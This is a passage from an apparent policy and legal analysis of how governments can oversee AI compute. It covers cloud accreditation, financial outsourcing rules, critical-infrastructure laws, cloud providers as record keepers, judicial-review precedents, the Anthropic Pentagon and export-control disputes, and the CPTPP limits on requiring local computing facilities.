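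Canada's rental fund uses price to influence where firms compute. A small firm with the US$553,000 bill from the earlier example would pay about US$184,000 if it rented in Canada and US$276,000 if it rented abroad. A company with a good reason to use a foreign data centre can still do so, which a localisation rule would not allow. But through the fund, Canada learns only about the firms it supports, not about a Canadian data centre's other tenants.

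Another part of the strategy offers up to C$700 million towards commercial data centres. The first award, of up to C$240 million, went to the Canadian AI developer Cohere, which planned to use a new site in Canada. Although Canada paid for this capacity, the American company CoreWeave would operate the machines.

### How much of the market the state can buy

Public programmes are small next to commercial data centres. By the earlier calculation, a single 200-megawatt site could hold about 125,500 H100s. India's whole pool has less than a third as many chips, most of them spread among private suppliers, and Isambard-AI has about 4 per cent as many. The state-owned system that India has ordered for a government data centre in Delhi will perform about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If that figure refers to 16-bit numbers, the system will match roughly 1,100 H100s. Indian states are adding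 their own programmes, but these won't change the proportions much. IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026), for example, describes a shared service for departments, institutions and selected start-ups.

Purchasing gives a government influence over domestic researchers and young companies, for whom a 40 per cent discount can decide whether a project happens, but little over a foreign lab that can rent ten thousand chips at the market price. In Johor, where much of the demand comes from abroad, the Malaysian government would have to become a very large customer before its contract terms mattered to most operators.

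Public money does not remove the dependence on American chips either. NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google supply the processors in India's pool, and the British machines use NVIDIA and Intel chips. A state that owns its GPUs can keep running them if the United States changes its export rules, but it may be unable to replace them. India is developing its own processors, though none was ready to take over this work. In the meantime, Davies and Vipra's warning about subsidising incumbents applies both to the Indian conglomerates that own the servers and to the American firms that sell them the chips.

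### Accredited suppliers and their private customers

Governments also set terms for the firms that run government systems. With accreditation, a central body checks suppliers against a common standard and departments buy from those that pass, so each department does not have to negotiate terms separately.

Australia introduced its Hosting Certification Framework in 2021, partly because Chinese investors had bought a large stake in the parent company of Global Switch, whose Sydney data centre held defence data. The government had decided to move that data out. Since mid-2022, federal agencies have had to use certified hosts for "protected" data and for systems that serve the whole government. At the higher level of certification, the government can set conditions on who owns and controls the host. At the lower level, the host accepts financial terms that protect the government if it has to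 leave because the host's ownership changes. Certified hosts agree to these terms in advance, whereas investment screening can begin only once there is a buyer.

India's accreditation of cloud providers is separate from the IndiaAI panel and much older. MeitY accredits providers after an audit by STQC, its testing and certification directorate, and departments make accreditation a condition of their tenders. One tender, published in the Ministry of Steel's *Replies to Pre Bid Queries*, also required a "government community cloud", an environment reserved for public bodies, with the main and backup data centres in different earthquake zones. American providers, including Amazon and Microsoft, have obtained accreditation, so the scheme lets India enforce terms on foreign firms without excluding them.

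Whether a procurement term affects private customers depends on what it covers. Conditions on ownership affect all of a host's customers because they apply to the whole company. Requirements for guards, fences and backup power affect everyone in a shared building. Rules about users and data are easier to confine to a separate environment, as Amazon does in the United States with its GovCloud regions. But providers don't always want to pay for separation. In the steel ministry's tender, a bidder asked the ministry to accept a virtual private cloud, which uses software to isolate a customer on shared infrastructure, as an alternative to the government cloud.

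The procurement terms that spread most easily cover the building and its owner, but terms about the customers would do more to help govern AI. A government could try to add these by accrediting only hosts that identify every tenant, including private ones, with more than a stated amount of total processing performance (TPP). A provider that earns a large share of its income from public contracts might agree. One that rents its chips almost entirely to foreign labs would leave the scheme.

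A cloud provider loses more business by leaving a government's list of accredited providers when other bodies rely on the same list. In March 2023 SEBI, India's securities regulator, told the exchanges, brokers and funds it supervises to use only cloud providers accredited by MeitY, the electronics and IT ministry. A provider that can do without government contracts may still want accreditation so that it can sell to the securities industry.

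## Sector regulators

SEBI's instruction binds brokers and funds, so it affects cloud providers only through what those customers must require of them. Most financial rules on cloud computing work this way, and regulators can use them to learn how a bank uses the chips it rents. A few newer laws bind the seller of compute directly, because so many banks, hospitals and ministries depend on the same data centres. A regulator with power over the seller could in principle learn about all its customers, including AI labs that no other agency supervises. Whether the regulator may request that information depends on the purpose for which the legislature gave it the power.

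### Outsourcing rules for banks

Outsourcing means paying another firm for work a bank would otherwise do itself, and it includes renting computers. The bank remains responsible for the work, so supervisors want it to choose suppliers carefully and be able to keep operating if it loses one.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, sets its rules for banks in Notice 658, in force since December 2024. India's rules come from a Reserve Bank direction on IT outsourcing that took effect in October 2023. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds under Prudential Standard CPS 230, which has applied since July 2025.

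Under all three regimes, a bank must assess the risks before it signs a contract, keep a right for itself and its supervisor to inspect the supplier, and plan for the end of the contract. It must also consider the danger of depending too heavily on one supplier. None of the three sets a numerical cap on that dependence, such as 40 per cent of a bank's systems with one supplier. Banks would struggle to meet a strict cap because a few American companies dominate the market.

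The supervisors collect different information. APRA receives a list of each bank's material service providers every year, and Singapore's banks keep a register of the services they outsource. In November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines under which financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems. A supervisor can ask for such an inventory without any AI statute. India has the strictest rule on speed, requiring a supplier to report a cyber incident soon enough for the bank to tell the Reserve Bank within six hours of its discovery.

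### Moving a loan model to a foreign cloud

Suppose an Australian bank wants to score loan applications with an AI model that runs on a cloud provider's GPUs abroad. Under CPS 230 it has to take roughly these steps first:

1. It decides whether the provider is a "material service provider". Credit assessment and core technology services both count unless the bank can justify leaving them out, so this provider almost certainly is one.
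2. It assesses the provider, including the risks of its location and of how much else the bank already runs there.
3. It negotiates a contract that settles who controls the data, covers subcontractors and gives APRA access to documents and premises.
4. It works out how it would go on assessing loans if the service failed, and how it would leave the provider.
5. It notifies APRA before entering the agreement, because the service is offshore. With a domestic provider, it could wait until 20 business days after signing.

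APRA doesn't have to approve the move, but if it finds serious weaknesses in how the bank manages such risks, it can impose licence conditions or make the bank hold more capital.

The fourth step is harder for an AI system than for a database. Another provider may have no suitable GPUs free, and if the first provider supplied the model as well as the chips, the bank may have nothing to transfer.

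An Indian bank would have to choose a country whose courts uphold confidentiality agreements, preserve the Reserve Bank's right to inspect the foreign site, and follow the localisation rule for payment data. A bank in Singapore would enter the service in its register and, if the service was material, secure audit rights for MAS.

These rules affect sellers indirectly. Boulougouris and colleagues note that CPS 230 makes banks impose terms on data centre operators covering resilience, incident notification and offshoring. When every large bank asks for the same clauses, a provider will probably put them in its standard contract. But the clauses protect the bank's own service, so APRA learns nothing about the provider's other customers.

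### Four powers over sellers

| Power | Trigger | What officials can require | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK regime for critical third parties | The Treasury designates a provider on which finance depends | Information, compliance with special rules, specific actions | Public censure, limits or bans on serving financial firms |
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | A data asset mainly serves government or other critical infrastructure, or a minister adds it | Ownership details, incident reports, risk plans, specific actions | Civil penalties, and prison for disobeying some emergency directions |
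| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, not yet law | A data centre reaches 1 megawatt (MW), or 10 MW if it serves only its owner | Registration, security measures, incident reports, inspections | Fines, including daily fines |
| Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | A firm provides cloud services from a local base | Registration, information, help in enforcing Malaysian law | Prosecution, loss of registration |

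### Britain's critical third parties

A cloud outage hit many British financial firms at once in October 2025, and a parliamentary committee reported on AI in financial services the following January (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). In July 2026 the Treasury made its first designations under a power it had held since 2023. It named companies from the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). None of them is a specialised GPU cloud like CoreWeave, which rents mainly to AI developers.

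Three of the four companies are based in Ireland or Luxembourg, so British regulators will need help from their European counterparts. In January 2026 the two sides agreed to coordinate, two months after the EU made its own designations, of 19 technology firms (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026).

Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, the Treasury must first believe that a failure of the provider's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then write rules for the provider, demand documents, commission expert reports and, with a warrant, enter its premises. They can also direct it to "do anything specified in the direction". If a direction aims to reduce a threat to the financial system, a provider that obeys it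 in good faith is generally immune from claims for damages. Customers who lost service as a result could not normally sue, which removes a strong reason for a cloud firm to resist.

The direction power is poorly suited to reaching AI labs, although its wording is broad. The power to make rules covers only services to financial firms, while the section on directions lacks that limit and requires only that a direction be "necessary or expedient" for one of the regulator's objectives. Suppose a provider had promised most of its spare GPUs to one lab, and several banks were counting on them to recover from an outage. The Bank of England could reasonably ask how much capacity was left, but it would have much more trouble justifying a question about what the lab was training. The government has also said that oversight covers only the systemic services these providers supply to finance, and the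 Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* describes a focus on disruption to services.

The sanctions are awkward to use. The chapter gives regulators no power to fine a provider. They can publish a censure, or restrict the provider's dealings with financial firms, but only if the restriction will not itself threaten financial stability. The Treasury designated these providers because losing their services could threaten that stability. A complete ban on Amazon or Microsoft is therefore hard to imagine, but a limit on new contracts could work, like the Reserve Bank of India's bans on new card customers. AFME, a trade body for banks, points out that its members would have to carry out any ban and wants them to have 18 months to do so.

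### Australia's infrastructure Act

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers data storage and processing as one of eleven sectors. A commercial data asset is critical if the provider knowingly uses it wholly or mainly for government customers or to handle business-critical data for operators of other critical infrastructure. The operator must report who owns and controls the asset, maintain a risk management programme, and report within 12 hours any cyber incident that has a significant impact. The Department of Home Affairs can demand further information for its work under the Act.

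The minister can also direct an operator to do something, or to stop, when there is a risk to national security. The minister must first have an adverse assessment from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, and be satisfied that no other regulatory system could deal with the risk. The Act gives the government stronger powers for serious incidents, including the power to order the operator to hand over information or take a particular action. If a cyber incident is severe enough and the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with it, the Australian Signals Directorate, the electronic intelligence agency, can work on the operator's systems itself.

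Disobeying an emergency order to act can bring two years in prison. Ignoring an ordinary ministerial direction carries a much weaker civil penalty, about A$412,500 for a company in 2025. That is less than the cost of renting 256 chips for a month at US$3 per chip per hour.

In March 2026 the government proposed to strengthen the direction powers so that it could act before a threat materialised. According to Boulougouris and colleagues, the minister could impose governance controls on an operator, such as excluding some shareholders from votes that affect an asset's security. This power would overlap with investment screening but would not require a new share purchase.

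A site that trains models for a foreign lab and has no government or infrastructure customers falls outside the Act's ordinary test. But the minister can add other assets in the sector that are critical to economic stability, defence or national security. Australia could therefore extend the Act to its largest AI data centres without a new statute. It could then ask who rents the chips, if that mattered to the asset's security. Of the powers over sellers, this one comes closest in purpose to governing advanced AI, because a minister might sincerely regard a customer's access as a security risk. It would still be a poor basis for allocating compute among harmless customers.

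### The British cyber bill and Singapore's new licences

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before parliament at the start of December 2026. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). After royal assent, the data centre duties will still need secondary legislation, following consultation, before they take effect, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. Cloud providers already have security and incident-reporting duties under regulations from 2018.

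The bill would make data centres an essential service, with the communications regulator Ofcom as their supervisor. The UK government's *Data centres* sets the main threshold at 1 MW of rated IT load, which is the power for the computers without the cooling. At 10.2 kW for each eight-chip H100 server, 1 MW supports:

1,000 ÷ 10.2 ≈ 98 servers

98 × 8 = 784 chips

784 × 15,832 ≈ 12.4 million TPP

This happens to be almost the same as the 12 million in the American rule on remote access. With H100s, the bill would cover nearly every commercial site large enough to concern American export officials. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so a small site that used them could exceed the American threshold but stay below the British one.

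Operators would have to register, manage risks to their systems, and report significant incidents within 24 hours and give fuller details within 72. Ofcom could inspect sites, interview staff and demand information. For the more serious breaches, the bill as introduced in November 2025 allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Ten operators earn 80 per cent of the industry's revenue, which should make the regime easier to run.

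Operators give names, addresses and contacts on the registration form, but no information about GPUs or tenants. Ministers could add questions by secondary legislation, and a GPU count would be easy to justify because a hall full of expensive chips is an obvious target. Operators must also warn customers probably affected by an incident, so they will need a current customer list. If an operator leases a hall to a cloud company, however, its list will include that company but not the lab that rents from it.

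A data centre could meet its security duties, protecting its systems and reporting every incident on time, and still train a dangerous model. The bill would also let the government direct operators in response to imminent threats to national security, which comes closer to controlling how data centres are used. In August the government proposed further powers, including a possible ban on essential services buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). If such a ban covered data centres, it could restrict whose chips they install.

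Ministers have also begun to address AI in the bill. An amendment of 19 October should help the government learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The bill remains a general cyber law, but the amendment suggests that a government can add AI provisions to such a law without drafting a separate one.

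Singapore has gone further with licensing. Its Digital Infrastructure Bill, passed on 7 October, requires a resilience licence for data centres whose computers need at least 10 MW, and for cloud providers that earn an average of S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need one. Fines can reach S$1 million or 10 per cent of turnover in Singapore. Operators may also face action if they miss the economic promises they made, which gives officials a way to enforce the promises that win a capacity competition. The revenue test suits a law about disruption in Singapore, but a provider that rents every chip to customers abroad would not meet it, and would need a licence only if its data centre reached the 10 MW threshold.

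### Malaysia's cloud licence

Malaysia has required cloud providers with a local base to register for a class licence since January 2022. Any qualifying firm can get this standard licence by registering, so officials do not choose among applicants as they do for scarce radio frequencies. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission administers it under the 1998 Act. The licence covers cloud services, and a landlord that provides only space and power for a tenant's machines does not appear to need one.

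The Act also lets the commission require information relevant to its functions. Licensees must give reasonable help, on request, in preventing crimes and enforcing Malaysian law, including to protect national security.

These powers are relevant to the Speedmatrix affair, in which the trade minister could not see what law to use. If Speedmatrix was renting out chips in Johor as a cloud service, it probably needed to register, and the commission could have asked about that service. Acting on the answer would have been harder, because renting chips to Alibaba broke no Malaysian law that anyone identified, and a duty to help enforce the law does not make new conduct illegal. Malaysia could try to require customer records in the licence conditions, which would be quicker than passing the monitoring law it is considering. A provider could object that enforcing American chip controls is not a communications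 regulator's role.

### Lower switching costs

Competition law applies to cloud providers whatever their customers do. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished a two-year investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending on rented infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider in a year. The causes included technical barriers, Microsoft's software licensing, and egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their systems.

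Suppose an AI developer stores a petabyte of training data (a million gigabytes) with one provider and wants to copy it to another's GPUs. At an assumed fee of five US cents per gigabyte, the copy costs $50,000, about 9 per cent of the $553,000 that the university team in the earlier example would pay for a month of chips. The large providers waived these fees in 2024 for customers who leave altogether, but the waiver does not help a developer who wants to use two clouds at once. In September 2025, Google stopped charging customers in Britain and the EU for transfers between clouds they use at the same time.

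The authority's inquiry group recommended that the authority consider designating Amazon and Microsoft under a 2024 law on digital markets. Designation would allow the authority to impose conduct rules on the two companies. The group did not ban egress fees, and by the end of 2025 the authority had not opened a designation investigation into either company.

Cheaper switching between providers helps small developers find better prices or idle chips. A competition authority can also act against a dominant provider that unfairly refuses a rival. But it has no basis for preferring a hospital to an advertising firm, or a careful lab to a reckless one. Easier switching can even weaken control over compute, since a customer that one provider rejects for safety reasons can more easily move its work to another.

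### Providers as record keepers

Nothing so far requires a cloud provider to check what kind of AI work a customer is doing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument for such a duty in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They compare cloud providers with banks, which must identify customers and watch for money laundering, and with airlines, which check passengers' identities and can refuse to carry them. Governments use these firms as intermediaries because they already deal with the people the state wants to supervise.

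"Governing Through the Cloud" proposes four roles for cloud providers. As *securers*, they protect models and data from theft. As *record keepers*, they record who used how much compute. As *verifiers*, they confirm customers' identities and some facts about their work. As *enforcers*, they limit or cut off access for customers who break the rules. Providers could hold the records themselves and share them only when an official had a legal reason to ask, with automatic reporting limited to defined cases such as a very large training run.

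Besides telling training from inference, providers could probably use their billing and hardware data to work out how much compute a job consumed. They cannot learn what data a model trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out the accounting, based on the same group's work:

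Operations = peak speed of a chip × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

Take the lab that rents 1,600 H100s. If it uses them for 180 days and reaches 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers:

(9.895 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 15,552,000 × 1,600 ≈ 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is close to the 10²⁵ operations used to train a model like GPT-4. If the lab split the work evenly between two providers, each would see only half. The 2026 proposal therefore adds a system for providers to share information, with reports to the American export agency twice a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard in which providers count chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, but this also fails if nobody adds up the totals from different providers. Competing providers that shared customer details might also need protection from competition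 law.

Privacy is another objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an argument that customer checks conflict with privacy rules, and questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. Heim and colleagues answer that they want to cover only the few companies at the frontier, and that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation protect individuals far more than companies. This answer is good for identity checks and compute totals, but weaker for automated monitoring of what customers ask a model to do, because that would inevitably include personal messages.

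Inference also makes the checks harder. Training usually involves a large customer and a long contract, whereas *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that inference providers receive vast numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. The cloud provider may know which company runs a chatbot but not who uses it. Anyone who can download a capable model can also run it outside the large clouds.

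There is little practical evidence to settle these disputes. President Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the order a functional precedent, but this is an overstatement because the duties never took effect.

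### Who could ask for these records now?

Britain's financial regulators could ask the four designated providers about capacity to protect financial stability. Once the cyber bill is in force, Ofcom could question many more firms, but about security and continuity rather than capacity. Australia's Home Affairs department could seek customer records if an asset's security depended on them. Malaysia's communications commission could seek such records from registered cloud providers to carry out its duties under the 1998 Act. None of these bodies has a general duty to find out who is training advanced AI.

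Suppose the operator in the earlier example, with 2,000 H100s of which a lab rents 1,600, could be in any of four cities. Its servers need about 2.55 MW:

2,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kW = 2,550 kW

- In London, the operator would come under Ofcom's supervision when the new duties begin.
- In Sydney, it would stay outside the infrastructure Act unless it served the right customers or a minister added it.
- In Singapore, it would fall below both the 10 MW threshold and the 3 MW threshold for the separate energy-efficiency licence.
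- In Johor, it would probably have to register as a cloud provider.

The lab would have no sector regulator in any of these states, and so no supervisor to notify before it starts a training run. It would still have to obey criminal law and, if it uses personal data, privacy law. A bank that trained the same model would answer to its supervisor for the contract, the data and the exit plan.

The gap widens if the lab runs its own chips in its own building, because no outside provider then keeps records of its work. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want internal use to count. The British bill does not cover a data centre below 10 MW that serves only its owner. Ten megawatts is enough for about 7,840 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in 149 days at their theoretical peak on 16-bit numbers.

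## What the law allows old powers to be used for

An AI lab that runs its own chips in its own building may have no sector regulator, but it still needs electricity, building permits and new chips every few years. A government that wants to question the lab or deny it compute may be tempted to use whichever approval the lab needs next. If the lab sues, the court will ask whether the legislature granted the power for that purpose. Hardly any case law concerns compute yet, so the best guides are rulings from other industries and two American disputes over AI models.

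### What a court asks

Courts in Britain, Malaysia, India and other countries with English-derived law start with the words of the statute. If officials have acted outside them, the government normally loses. Malaysia's chip directive is vulnerable to such a challenge because the Act it was issued under covers unlisted goods only when they may serve a weapons programme.

Even broadly worded powers have limits, however. In the leading English case, *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers in the south-east complained that a marketing board paid them too little for their milk, and asked the minister to send their complaint to an investigating committee. The statute left that choice to the minister and listed no criteria. The minister refused, partly because a report in the farmers' favour would have created pressure to act on it. The House of Lords held that avoiding embarrassment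 was not a valid reason, because a minister must use a discretion to promote the policy and objects of the Act, which judges find by reading the whole Act.

Malaysia's Federal Court applied similar reasoning to permit conditions in the *Sri Lempah* case (1979). A company wanted to develop land it owned in Kuala Lumpur, and the land authorities agreed only if it exchanged its permanent title for a 99-year lease. The court struck down that condition because it did not relate to the development. A duty to report GPUs would face the same objection if it were added to a land approval in Johor. The duty would be easier to defend as a condition of tax relief, where the government is granting a benefit.

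In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court ruled against the Treasury for using a counter-terrorism statute to cut an Iranian bank off from British finance because of Iran's nuclear programme. To decide whether this was proportionate, the court asked whether the aim was important enough, whether the measure was rationally connected to it, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the benefit justified the harm. By five votes to four, the judges found no good reason for singling out this bank when other Iranian banks presented the same risk. A larger majority held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before acting. A government that cut one AI lab off from computing power, but not others with equally dangerous models, could lose on the same grounds.

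English courts apply this full proportionality test mainly when human rights law protects the interest at stake, or when a statute requires it, as the UK's investment-screening Act does for final orders. Otherwise they ask whether the decision was unreasonable, which is an easier test for the government to pass.

Proportionality also affects how much information officials can demand. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) expected companies to object that compute checks would expose private or proprietary information. They proposed collecting only a few facts, such as whether a training run had passed a compute threshold, and not collecting the training data.

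### A refused grid connection

Suppose a company wants to connect a 100-megawatt data centre to the grid, and a foreign AI lab will use nearly all of the centre's capacity. The energy regulator blocks the connection because it considers the lab careless about safety.

Under Britain's Electricity Act 1989, a distributor must generally connect anyone who asks, unless this would be unreasonable "in all the circumstances". That exception probably would not justify refusing an AI lab because it is untrustworthy. Read alone, the phrase might cover such a customer, but the regulator's principal objective is to protect present and future energy consumers, and what the lab trains has no obvious bearing on their bills or supply.

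The Canadian case *Roncarelli v Duplessis* (1959) comes close to these facts. Quebec's premier had a Montreal restaurateur's liquor licence cancelled because the restaurateur kept posting bail for Jehovah's Witnesses. Canada's Supreme Court ordered the premier to pay damages personally. Posting bail was as unrelated to serving alcohol as model safety is to a substation's capacity.

The refusal would be even harder to defend if the regulator had never told the data centre what it suspected. The regulator would also have to explain why it refused all 100 megawatts when the company might have accepted a different tenant.

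An energy regulator may lawfully act on some kinds of distrust. If the lab has weak finances and may leave after a year, other consumers could end up paying for power lines that nobody uses, so the regulator could ask for a deposit. When thousands of chips start and stop together in a large training run, a site's demand can rise and fall abruptly, so the regulator could ask for batteries or limits on sudden changes. These conditions would apply to any customer with the same finances or pattern of use.

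Officials whose real concern is AI safety might write a letter that cites grid stability instead. Whether this works depends largely on what else they have written or said, since emails and speeches can reveal the real reason. When motives are mixed, courts commonly ask whether the improper one materially affected the decision.

Winning in court may not get the data centre its electricity. A court usually sends the decision back, and the regulator can refuse again for a better reason. After *Padfield*, the minister referred the complaint to the committee, which sided with the farmers, but the minister declined to follow its advice. A delay of a year or two would also use up much of the useful life of chips the lab had already ordered.

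The same refusal would be legally safer under a statute with a security purpose, such as Australia's infrastructure Act, if the statute covered the data centre.

### Two rulings on one blacklisting

The first American dispute concerns access to Anthropic's Claude models in government systems, not access to compute. It is still useful evidence because officials used statutes about sabotage against a domestic company that had refused a contract term.

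The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted most of these uses but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and those courts reached conflicting results.

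| Test | California district court, August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The statute covers sabotage by "an adversary", not open disagreement over a contract | The statute covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a system, so bad intent is unnecessary |
| Purpose | The government was punishing public criticism | The government was responding to the refusal of a term it considered essential |
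| Need for the measure | Officials recorded no real consideration of milder options | The Pentagon had ample support for finding a security risk |
| Hearing | Anthropic should have had notice beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The rulings conflict partly because "any person" in one statute covers more people than "an adversary" in the other, but the courts also read the facts differently. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not alter its models once the Pentagon had installed them, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That is close to the singling-out problem in *Bank Mellat*. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority gave more weight to occasions when Claude's restrictions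 had stopped it from doing what government users asked, and also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad.

The panel split two to one. Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the second statute as aimed at deliberate subversion through deception, and warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon disliked would be a security risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) takes up that warning. CCIA, a technology industry association, has an interest in the outcome, but the concern is sound, because if intent doesn't matter, an openly negotiated limit on use can have the same legal consequences as hidden malicious code.

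The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. Even if the ruling stands, it concerns what the Pentagon and its contractors may buy, and a government has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to decide whom a private data centre may serve.

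On 27 February Hegseth also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the order would have barred a cloud company with a defence contract from renting chips to Anthropic, even for unrelated work. It would therefore have restricted compute, although the parties were not arguing about that. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the order.

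The Californian ruling also shows that procedural mistakes can invalidate a designation. The law required a written finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress. Hegseth repeated the statutory phrase without giving an explanation. The official negotiating the contract provided the risk assessment, although Pentagon rules assigned it to the intelligence under secretary. Ministers elsewhere who want to cut off a data centre could avoid these mistakes by recording the alternatives they considered and keeping the negotiator out of the assessment.

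### Export controls on a model

In the second dispute, the government used trade law, again targeting models rather than compute. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

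Officials acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once and needs no public rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had used such letters for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, but never this broadly.

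The dispute was over whether using a model remotely exports anything. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic's users sent questions and received answers, but never saw the model's parameters, design or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release. The government could reply that foreign developers can extract some of the technology by training their own models on the answers. But the rules exclude compiled software from the same provision, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

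The letter also went beyond the purpose of the rule it cited, which concerned military-intelligence users from certain countries, because it covered nearly every foreigner. One critic quoted by Gizmodo said that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". Rozenshtein, however, found the legal framework at least plausible, particularly for a model's parameters or for outputs that help with cyberattacks. But the parameters stayed on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would not have justified cutting off ordinary users.

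The sides also disagreed about the danger. A former White House official said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and produce a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, a court applying *Bank Mellat* would ask why Commerce had acted against only one company.

No such judgment came before the order ended. A user of the models sued on 23 June, and three days later Commerce restored access to Mythos for selected organisations. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order lasted 18 days and worked throughout because Anthropic chose to comply. A legally doubtful power can therefore be very effective in the short term, especially against a company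 that needs the government's goodwill.

The episode suggests that export law is a safer basis for controlling chips than for controlling remote use of computing power. The American data-centre rule of November attaches its conditions to the supply of hardware, which is the safer course. A host state whose export statute covers only goods would have even less basis for a letter like Commerce's.

### Advice that nobody has to follow

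Ministers can give advice without a trigger, a hearing or a new regulation, so advice is the quickest way to influence a data centre. But if operators ignore it, as they could ignore Malaysia's notice about Megaspeed, the government has nothing to enforce.

A firm that loses its hosting because of such advice also has trouble challenging it in court. Courts usually review decisions that change someone's legal position, and the government can say that the landlord was free to ignore the advice. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that published guidance is generally unlawful only if it approves or encourages unlawful conduct, which is hard to show when the advice is to avoid a customer.

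The landlord also takes a legal risk. A binding order will often excuse it from performing a lease, but advice usually won't. A landlord that evicts a tenant on an agency's recommendation could owe damages unless the lease allows termination for sanctions or regulatory reasons. A cautious landlord will therefore ask for an order, which the agency may have no power to give.

Courts can sometimes review a government statement even when the government calls it advice. The government asked the Northern District of California to disregard Hegseth's ban on commercial activity because he plainly lacked the authority to issue it. The court refused because the announcement, made in a social media post, demanded immediate compliance from companies that depended on the Pentagon for contracts. Law firms were already advising clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024),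 the US Supreme Court likewise allowed a claim to proceed that New York's financial regulator had pressured insurers to drop a gun-rights group because of its views. That case depended on American free-speech law, so a data centre's tenant in Malaysia would need a different legal argument.

Voluntary arrangements can become hard to refuse once officials have shown how they might respond to a refusal. The Trump administration calls its framework for the most capable AI models voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says that the June order turned it into a licensing system in practice. The administration had not released the text when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic uncertainties, including which models the framework covers. Without the text, outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials are exceeding their powers.

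### What trade agreements say about computing facilities

Domestic law may permit a measure that a treaty forbids. The most direct limit is in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Malaysia, Singapore, Australia, Canada and the UK. Under article 14.13, a member may not require a company covered by the agreement to "use or locate computing facilities" in its territory as a condition of doing business there. Computing facilities are servers and storage devices for commercial use, a term that includes racks of GPUs.

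The article has an exception for legitimate public policy objectives. A government relying on it must not discriminate arbitrarily, disguise a restriction on trade, or restrict the facilities more than the objective requires. The rule also does not cover financial institutions, government procurement, or information that a company holds for the government.

Suppose Malaysia required every AI company with Malaysian customers to run its models on chips in Malaysia, so that inspectors could examine them. Inspection is probably a legitimate objective. But a government challenging the rule would argue that Malaysia could demand records instead, wherever the chips are, and Malaysia would have to show why records were not enough. If Malaysia copied India's payment-data rule, it could rely on the exclusion for finance, at least for firms that count as financial institutions.

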